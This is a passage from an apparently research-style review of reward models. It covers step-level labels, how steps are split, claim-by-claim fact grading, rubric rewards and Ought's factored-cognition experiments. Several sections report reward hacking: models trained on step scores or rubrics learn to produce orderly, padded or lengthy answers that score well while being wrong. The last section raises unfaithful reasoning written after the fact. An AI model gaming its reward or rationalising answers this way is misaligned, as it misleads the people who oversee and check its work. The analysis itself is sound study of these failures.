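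More completions would reduce the random error in a soft label but would not fix this, because they would estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. For hard labels, they would make the first mistake more common. With 32 completions, the wrong step in the example would pass 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more successes, using every threshold from one completion in eight to seven in eight, and their reward models got worse as the threshold rose.

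The third method is to have another language model judge whether each step is correct. This at least evaluates the step itself, though the judge can be wrong too.

### Picking an answer and finding the mistake

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from each source and tested the resulting reward models in two ways. In the first test, the reward model chose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven maths benchmarks, and the choice counted as correct if its final answer was right. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to identify the first faulty step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that marks every solution as sound scores zero.

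| Source of the step labels | Solutions in training | Right answers when picking from eight | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (an earlier public dataset, Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling (Zhang and colleagues' own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model (the same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

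The bottom three models in the table rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The model trained on human labels had the smallest dataset and was the best at finding errors, but it was slightly worse at picking answers than the two models above it. The order in the third column carries little weight, because the scores span only 1.6 points and a simple majority vote beat every model with 66.2%. The gaps in the last column are much too large to ignore.

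The tests can disagree because a solution with an error in its steps may still reach the right answer. On the first test, a reward model that detects the error may lose a point for marking the solution down, while one that misses it gains. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and the model trained on human labels did so in 28.2%.

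Sampling also seems to have caused the other error described above, in which sound steps in hard problems often get bad labels because the model can't finish the solution. The model trained on Zhang and colleagues' own sampled labels recognised 91% of sound solutions to school problems, but only 41% of sound solutions in OlympiadBench, another set of olympiad-level problems. A model trained on human labels recognised 87% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, even though those labels covered only easier competition problems.

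Some process reward models had in effect become outcome reward models. In four public ones, the last step, which normally contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Developers who tune a reward model only to pick right answers have little reason to notice this.

The meaning of the label also affects how to combine the scores. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, a solution that scores 60% after each of three steps has a 60% chance of being right, but multiplying the scores would give only 22%. For models trained on sampled labels, Zhang and colleagues picked solutions best when they used only the last score. For models trained on human or judge labels, the product or the minimum of the scores worked better.

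To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which sampling and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then used the same method with more data to train a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, and compared it with an outcome reward model of the same size. The process model picked a right answer 69.3% of the time and the outcome model 68.9%, but their scores for finding errors were 78.3 and 38.9. As in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, which used much easier problems, the two models differed very little in final answers but greatly in their ability to check the working.

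### What counts as a step

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) observes that an outcome reward model is formally a process reward model with a single step.

Under that paper's definition, a step can be any size from a single token to the whole answer, and developers have to choose the size.

Most methods divide solutions into steps at line breaks or similar marks in the text. *PDCR* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, describes such rules as more common than the alternatives. Line breaks suit short solutions better than the long reasoning of newer models. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found that cutting at double line breaks produced many pieces that made little sense alone, so it used a language model to divide the text by meaning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts after a roughly fixed number of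 tokens, regardless of meaning. Program code is difficult to divide because its parts are nested. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* notes that scoring code line by line fragments the syntax, while scoring it function by function gives too little feedback.

*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's output into steps at the 2% of tokens where the model was least confident. Only 2.7% of those tokens were line breaks. Mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of the text but contained 21% of the splits, so the model was often least sure in the middle of a line. In code, 80% of the splits fell in comments, mostly where the model was planning what to write next.

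Changing the positions at which a trained reward model's scores were read had little effect on accuracy. Liu and colleagues had four process reward models each pick from 64 solutions, first using scores at the model's usual step boundaries and then using scores at five random positions. Accuracy changed by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and one model did better with the random positions.

Step size during training matters more. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied it while training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The comparison was with GRPO, a widely used method in which a model writes several answers to a problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, including tokens that made success less likely. *ForkGRPO* (2026), which studies models that do not write strictly from left to right,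 estimates that 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers lowered the chance of success, and that helpful segments in failed answers were more common.

Guo and colleagues instead cut each answer into segments, had the model finish the answer nine times from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in success rate across it. The only feedback was still whether final answers were right. They tried placing a cut after every 2, 5 or 100 tokens that the model had been unsure of. Cutting after every 2 worked slightly better than after every 5, and cutting after every 100, which is close to treating the whole answer as one piece, did much worse. Because each cut requires nine completions, cutting after every 2 also used the most computation, and its small advantage may not justify the extra computation.

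The size of the benefit over GRPO is less certain, because it depends on whether learning is restricted to the tokens the model was unsure about. Guo and colleagues applied this restriction and cut after every 5 such tokens, and the model solved 56.7% of the test problems, against 45.7% with ordinary GRPO. GRPO with the same restriction reached 53.6%, so the smaller segments account for 3 of the 11 points. Without the restriction in either method, the gap was 9 points.

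For agents that use tools, the tool call is a more natural unit. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 questions that require several dependent calls to tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. Each step consists of the model's thought, its choice of tool, the tool's input and the tool's output. A process reward model and an outcome reward model, trained on data labelled by GPT-4o, each picked the best of 30 attempts by a small model. The process reward model picked a right answer 42.65% of the time and the outcome reward model 23.89%. After the researchers trained the small model on good examples, the process reward model reached 60.25%, 11 points ahead of the outcome reward model.

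They also changed what received a label in the process reward model's training, keeping the questions and the attempts the same:

| What received a label | With the tool's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole step | 60.25% | 55.43% |
| The thought, tool and input separately | 49.48% | 45.70% |

Process supervision's 11-point lead implies that the outcome reward model scored about 49%, so labelling the parts of a step separately would have removed almost all of that lead. Nath and colleagues suggest that the finer labels were noisy and too restrictive.

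Their result depends just as much on how they combined the scores. Ranking attempts by their highest-scoring step gave the 60.25%, while using the mean, minimum or product gave between 23% and 26%, far below the outcome reward model. Those other rules lower an attempt's score for a bad search even if the agent notices and searches again. The highest score also tended to come late in an attempt, when the agent had nearly reached the answer, so ranking by it may have worked partly by judging the outcome. The researchers compared these variants on the same questions they used for the headline result, so the 11 points probably overstate the benefit of process supervision somewhat.

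### Training on step scores

Training a system on step scores is riskier than using them to choose among finished answers. The scores often come from a trained model, and the system can learn to write steps that this model scores highly instead of learning to reason well.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, abandoned process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 in 2025, partly because the model being trained could game them. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken more computation and complicated the work. DeepSeek also found steps in general reasoning hard to define and hard to label, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek still thought such models useful for reranking answers and guiding searches, but not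 worth the extra computation in large-scale training. R1 learned mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. DeepSeek published no figures for the failed attempts, so its conclusion is an experienced developer's judgement and not the result of a controlled comparison.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble with attempts to split reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags and score the pieces using a judging model, fixed rules or the model's uncertainty. None of these attempts gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Rewards that looked plausible for linear algebra did not suit logic problems.

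A small experiment from July 2026 seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using rewards that a program can check. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for exceeding 1.5 times the reference length.

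| Reward | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) | Steps matching the reference (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

In experiments by Palandye and colleagues, accuracy was ten points higher when they rewarded steps than when they rewarded final answers. But the model trained only on step rewards had the least valid reasoning, which contradicts their abstract's claim that rewarding steps made the steps more valid. Its solutions were also the furthest from the reference length, and they often repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation.

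This model also had the lowest share of matching steps, even though its training rewarded them. Simple gaming of the reward is therefore a poor explanation, and with only 45 problems, chance may have played a part. Each result comes from a single training run. A mixture with 10% weight on steps scored 49.3%, below both pure rewards, which could reflect a real conflict between the two signals or an unlucky run. The step reward also drew on every number in the reference solution, which gave the model more information, so the ten-point difference does not isolate the effect of granularity.

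*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest case of gaming. The paper starts from a weakness of GRPO, which is that the model learns nothing from the rewards when all the answers in a group are wrong, because none is better than average. With eight answers and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens 66% of the time. A model with 1.5 billion parameters produced no right answer for 45.6% of the problems in a competition-level training set, and one full pass of GRPO training reduced that only to 39.9%.

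Step scores could fill the gap, since some wrong answers contain better reasoning than others. The simplest method is to multiply a solution's step scores and use the product as the reward. When Agrawal and colleagues did this on a set of hard problems, the reward rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. The model had learned to write orderly, numbered solutions that scored well but were still wrong. A second reward model gave these solutions an average of 0.03, while the first gave them 0.51. The first was the seven-billion-parameter version of Zhang and colleagues' process reward model. It had found errors in ordinary solutions better than any other public model of its size in their comparison, but it was much less reliable on solutions from a model trained to raise its scores.

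VeriGate uses step scores only when every answer in a group fails the final check. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the model learns from the final answers alone. The averages below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model across six maths benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers (Dr. GRPO, an improved version) | 26.6% |
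| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, used on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the restriction, which lifts the product of step scores from far below GRPO to slightly above it. VeriGate's more elaborate credit assignment adds about one point. Agrawal and colleagues report an overall improvement of about 20%, but this averages the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the gain is 3.0 over GRPO and only 1.2 over the improved version. For a seven-billion-parameter model they report 12%, or 1.6 points. Much of that 12% comes from a contest with 30 problems, where the model solved three instead of two.

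VeriGate was also harder to game. On the hard problems, its solutions scored 0.20 with the first reward model and 0.14 with the second, so the two scores were much closer. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning, which it may be, but both methods still solved fewer than 2% of those problems.

They prove that a model gains nothing under VeriGate from a trick that raises or rescales the scores of all its answers to a problem equally. The proof does not cover padding a solution with extra steps. VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so the first step of a ten-step solution that scores 0.5 throughout gets 5.0, while the first step of a four-step solution that scores 0.9 throughout gets only 3.6. VeriGate also uses step scores on exactly the problems the model cannot yet solve, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the reward model's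 scores matched correctness much less well on harder problem sets.

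## Experiments on grading text claim by claim or as a whole

Unlike a maths solution, a biography or a page of medical advice has no final answer that a program can check, so a grader has to judge the whole text or divide the judgment into parts.

### Counting true claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for claim-by-claim grading. They asked language models for short biographies of 183 people and scored them in three steps:

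1. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A language model supplied a first draft of the split.
2. Other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia.
3. The researchers calculated the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, and averaged it over the biographies.

FActScore grades individual facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The share of facts that were supported was 42.5% for the older OpenAI model InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search-based PerplexityAI.

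The score is an average over only the requests a model answered, so it leaves out the 14% that ChatGPT declined. If each refusal had counted as zero, ChatGPT would have scored 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, halving the gap between them.

Every fact also counts equally. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen. The answer makes ten true but trivial claims, such as that ibuprofen comes in tablets, then wrongly says that the two drugs are safe together. It scores 91%, because ten of its eleven claims are true. Without the trivial claims it would score 0%, and with ten more it would score 95%, but the advice is equally dangerous each time. If the false claim weighed as much as the ten others together, the score would be 50%. *VetScore* (2026), a measure for answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk, though someone has to decide how risky each claim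 is.

### Changing only the split

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models and split the same texts in seven ways. The checking method stayed the same. Four of the seven show the range:

| Way of splitting | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse prompt (from the WICE dataset) | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
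| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Fine prompt (Wanner and colleagues' own) | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| Grammar parser | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The number of claims had surprisingly little effect, since the fine prompt produced twice as many as the coarse one with the same average score. Bad claims were a bigger problem. For example, the parser turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". A Wikipedia article is unlikely to confirm that claim, so the parser's error lowered the score of the model that wrote the biography.

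GPT-4 ranked first under the other six methods but third under the parser, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Wanner and colleagues then removed every claim that the original sentence did not support, and GPT-4 still scored lower than ChatGPT (43.8% versus 45.1%). The other rank changes were small. For example, Alpaca 65B scored higher than InstructGPT under six methods and 0.4 points lower under the coarse prompt.

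The experiment can't show which score is right, because there is no agreed list of the claims in a text. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into a different number of claims than people did. But not every flawed split distorts the score. *VetScore* found problems in 11 of 120 splits, and correcting them changed the scores of those 11 passages by 0.07 on average.

### When splitting helps the checker

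*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested whether splitting texts makes verdicts more accurate, using four sets of texts that people had already labelled as supported or not. A checking model judged each text against retrieved evidence, either whole or in pieces. The table gives the model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

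| Text | Checker | Whole | Split with FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| The same claims with the sentences before them | MiniCheck | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| ChatGPT's answers to general questions | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and tends to hurt strong ones. It clearly hurt MiniCheck, but it improved AlignScore, which was barely better than guessing, by only two points. *MiniCheck* (2024) had also tested splitting and found that it made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four.

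The aggregation rule explains part of the harm. Hu and colleagues combined the checker's scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. Suppose a true text has four claims, and the checker gives three of them 0.95 but the fourth 0.05 because the split made it unclear. The plain mean is 0.73, but the harmonic mean is 0.17, so the system rejects the text. Under FActScore's plain average, the same mistake lowers the score by less than a quarter. This may be why the choice among sensible splits barely changed Wanner and colleagues' averages, while splitting lowered MiniCheck's performance by nine points.

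Better splits recovered much of the loss. With a method that produced five claims per answer instead of nine, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.3%, slightly higher than on whole answers. Having a model review and correct FActScore's splits raised the score with that method from 57.9% to 67.0%.

The best number of pieces also depended on the length of the text. Hu and colleagues joined up to nine single-sentence claims and split the result into a set number of pieces. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 with no split to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For single sentences, every split lowered F1.

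### Too small and too large

A claim can lose its meaning when a split removes its context. For example, "The company fired her because she reported the leak" can be split into "The company fired her" and "She reported the leak". Both may be true even if the company fired her for something else, since neither includes the false claim about the reason. Hu and colleagues found splits that lost relationships like this one, and others that left pronouns no longer referring to anyone. FActScore's method tended to split text too finely, while a method designed to keep only checkable claims tended to leave out context.

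The opposite error occurs when a claim is too large. A checker that reads "She was born in Lyon in 1921 and won a Nobel Prize" may find her birthplace and birth year in the evidence and accept the whole sentence without evidence for the prize. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring fault in its own system.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones helps only if the checker also gets the right evidence for each. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved accuracy when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but could make the results worse when every smaller claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

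In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tried to match the size of claims to the checker verifying them. They built claims containing one, two, four or more facts and measured how confident each checker was in its verdicts. With retrieved evidence, one Llama model was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about pairs of facts, and a T5 model about claims with four facts. The researchers then trained a small model to decide when to keep splitting claims, rewarding it when a split made the checker more confident.

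The checker's confidence rose by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The abstract also reports an average accuracy gain of 0.12 across datasets, but the detailed results show that gain only for claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. Accuracy often fell for claims from ChatGPT's biographies. For four-fact ChatGPT claims checked without evidence, accuracy was 51%, compared with 81% using FActScore's method, even though the checker's confidence was higher.

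A checker that accepted more claims would produce both results, even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones. Several of the older methods scored exactly 83.5% on four-fact ChatGPT claims and 39.2% on the PerplexityAI ones. A checker that rejected everything would get these scores if 83.5% of the first set and 39.2% of the second were false. In that case, accepting more claims would lower accuracy on the first set, which is mostly false, and raise it on the second, which is mostly true.

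### Checklists against overall judgments

A rubric, or checklist, can also penalise omissions because it breaks down what a good answer should have said, whereas FActScore breaks down only what the answer did say.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades medical answers criterion by criterion. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 262 physicians working across 60 countries helped develop it. Most criteria apply to one conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model decides whether an answer meets it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-generated search summaries. The median summary was graded on 12 criteria. Of all the criteria, 70% described something the answer should contain, and the rest described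 things to avoid.

Experts can still disagree when they grade an answer criterion by criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on the benchmark's consensus criteria. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest of the variation was specific to the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and a finer rubric would not supply the missing information.

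Physicians also disagree about whole answers. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better of two medical answers and were unanimous 55.2% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. On HealthBench's criteria, physicians agreed in nearly 78% of cases, but they passed answers 77% of the time, and two physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. HealthBench's kappa is therefore roughly 0.4 or a little less. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts who judged single criteria had a kappa of 0.589, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about equally well, with a kappa of 0.605. The three studies used different questions and experts, so these figures don't establish whether experts agree more on whole answers or on single criteria.

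A fairer test gives the same judge the same answers with and without a checklist. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) reports this test for eight judging models and six ways of writing the checklists. In one task the judges picked the better of two answers, and in the other they rated single answers from 1 to 5.

Checklists helped with the first task, where six of the eight judges agreed least with people when they had no checklist. Using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist. In the rating task, this selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48, which may be due as much to the data as to the checklists. The rating task had only 250 answers, and the experts' ratings correlated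 at 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones, whereas people agreed on over 90% of the pairs in the first task.

*RubricsTree* (2026) found a much larger gain when it compared its own tree of yes-or-no health criteria with an existing method that used general principles and an overall score. The correlation with six experts' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.291 with the existing method to 0.876 with the tree. But the two methods also asked the judge to consider different things, so better criteria could account for much of the gain.

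An answer can also meet most of a checklist and still be wrong. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Ruan et al., 2026) found that models covered over two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 for output accuracy. Coverage and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts with real-world verdicts, such as votes, prizes and acceptances, and compared models given only the texts' scores on the written criteria with models that also read the texts. Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, law and journalism, but as little as 61% in fields such as peer review and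 creative writing. The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the remainder reflects criteria they had missed, but they do not claim that it is knowledge people cannot put into words. Votes and prizes are also imperfect measures of quality.

### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric that ranks ordinary answers fairly well can fail once a model trains on it, just as step scores did in maths. A common reward is

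(weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a parent writes that a young baby has a fever. Telling the parent to seek urgent care is worth 10 points, and asking for the temperature, listing possible causes and avoiding an adult dose are worth 5 each. An answer that meets every criterion except the urgent advice scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. It loses no points for adding ten paragraphs, any of which might satisfy another criterion.

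In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical and science questions. They separated two ways the reward could mislead: the judge could misapply the rubric, or the rubric could leave something out.

To find the judge's errors, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three leading models. With the weak GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the errors, the judge credited a criterion with several requirements although one was missing. This is the same fault as accepting a large claim on partial evidence, and splitting such criteria might reduce it.

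The second problem remained even with the stronger judge. The three leading models compared medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
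| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues point to the content of the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding faults. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. After training, answers met more of the criteria for inclusion but slightly fewer of those for correctness or avoiding faults. They were also longer and contained more false claims. The imbalance is milder in HealthBench, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

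The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. They also trained only one model per setting and relied on AI judges for the overall ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated training three times and found the same pattern in medical models with four billion parameters. Coverage of the expected content rose by five points, but appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Appropriateness was measured by physicians' criteria that the training had not used. The same judge scored both measures, so the difference can't come from a change of judge. Two other judges, given no rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

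Stopping early may limit the damage. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent measure of quality rose at first and then fell while the rubric score kept improving. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

Either remedy can still miss a quality that nobody thought to put in the rubric. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) look for such qualities in preferences between whole answers and add them to the reward. In chat, science and medicine, this generally produced better answers than training on the rubric alone, the preferences alone, or a simple sum of several rewards.

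## Experiments on checking arguments and answers in parts

A judge who reads one step of an argument can tell whether it follows from the evidence shown, but may not be able to tell what that evidence leaves out. Supporters of factored cognition expect that many such judges, each reading a small part, can together check an argument that none of them has read in full. Researchers tried this first with people and later with AI systems.

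### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020) reports an experiment with human participants. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert chose quotations that undermined each step.

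Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims and the subclaims on quotations, with an average of 4.2 steps. Judges could not see the review and saw each step in isolation. Some estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming the subclaims were true, while others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations.

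Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates (the 50th is the median, and the 1st is close to the most sceptical judge's estimate) and accepted the step if that percentile was above a threshold. It then applied a weakest-link rule, rejecting the whole argument if any step was rejected.

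| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 42% | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 1st, 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| 2 | 25th, 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 50th, 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Ought chose the settings in the top three rows after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping over 80% of accepted claims true. The best result from a search through that many settings will be partly luck, and Ought had no new arguments to test the chosen settings on. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

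The method's accuracy rose only slightly, from 65% at depth 1 (33 of 51 arguments) to 69% at depth 2 (34 of 49). Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, up to 600 characters compared with 400 at depth 1, so even a larger gap might have come from the extra text. Ought therefore did not claim that the deeper arguments worked better. There is stronger evidence that judges did better with quotations than without them, since accuracy at depths 1 and 2 was above chance across a range of settings. Judges who saw only the claim, and had to call it true or false, judged 20 of 51 correctly.

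Ought read the errors the method made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% to learn why it failed. The method had accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But those details were scattered through the review, and the second expert could reply only with direct quotations of up to 200 characters.

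Eight of the nine arguments also contained steps that were still too complex. In one, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges did not notice that the claim did not follow from the subclaims, and the second expert could not point this out because no quotation from a review can show that something is missing from an argument.

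Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations and making the steps smaller. The first remedy seems clearly right. The second has a drawback under a weakest-link rule, because every extra step is another chance to reject a sound argument. Half the true claims passed with this setting. If rejections are independent, a 15% chance of rejecting each sound step would produce that result over 4.2 steps. At the same rate, an argument with 20 steps would pass only 4% of the time.

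The method also rejected twelve true claims. For six, the evidence was too indirect for a small argument, such as a review that never calls a film good but describes it warmly for a paragraph. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the rejections. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited two levels of support, so results could well be worse for claims from other sources.

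### Ten minutes each

A relay experiment that Ought supported in late 2018 divided work by time. The organisers recruited 103 volunteer programmers to solve puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require some mathematics and programming. Each person had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone new to the puzzle. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

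The players spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, which would often have been enough for one person to solve it alone, although some puzzles got far more time than others. The organisers concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they made no rigorous comparison. The players also had little practice at working this way.

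Players spent much of their time reading. One recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and said progress was easiest when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Errors were harder to hand on as self-contained jobs. One puzzle went through 41 people, but a one-line bug survived to the end because ten minutes was too short for any of them to understand how the parts of the program fitted together.

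### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided book summarisation into smaller tasks so that people could supervise work they had no time to check as a whole. Their software cut a book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model, and the researchers trained the model on these examples and choices.

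A person comparing two summaries had to read only the passage or lower-level summaries that the model had summarized. Collecting the same feedback from people who read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. Anyone who doubted a claim in the final summary could also trace it back through the lower-level summaries to the original text.

The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, with two people reading each book in full. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but the model's average was far below the human average. Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level, and the whole-book summaries often read like lists of events. Missing context also caused errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the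 model saw too little of the chapter and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

The unit of scoring probably contributed to both problems. People judged each summary only against the text it summarised, so an accurate summary of a mistaken summary could score full marks. Training also gave a passage summary no credit for keeping a detail that would matter 200 pages later. The model could therefore leave out a clue in a mystery, or resentment that builds through small remarks, at the first level without losing marks. Wu and colleagues thought more training at the top level might improve coherence, but training on every level worked no better than training on the opening passages and their combined summary.

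Errors accumulate in much simpler chains as well. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic expressions. Writing down each step raised its accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest expressions, but only from under 2% to 17% on those with three levels of nesting.

### Whether the model used its own steps

Written steps help a checker only if the model relied on them to reach its answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. A model that picks an answer first and then writes a plausible justification gives the checker nothing useful to inspect.

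*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting a model to reason. One of the test questions was whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

- In chain of thought, the model reasons freely in one text and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it still writes one text, but as a series of subquestions and answers: what animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, how big a pouch is.
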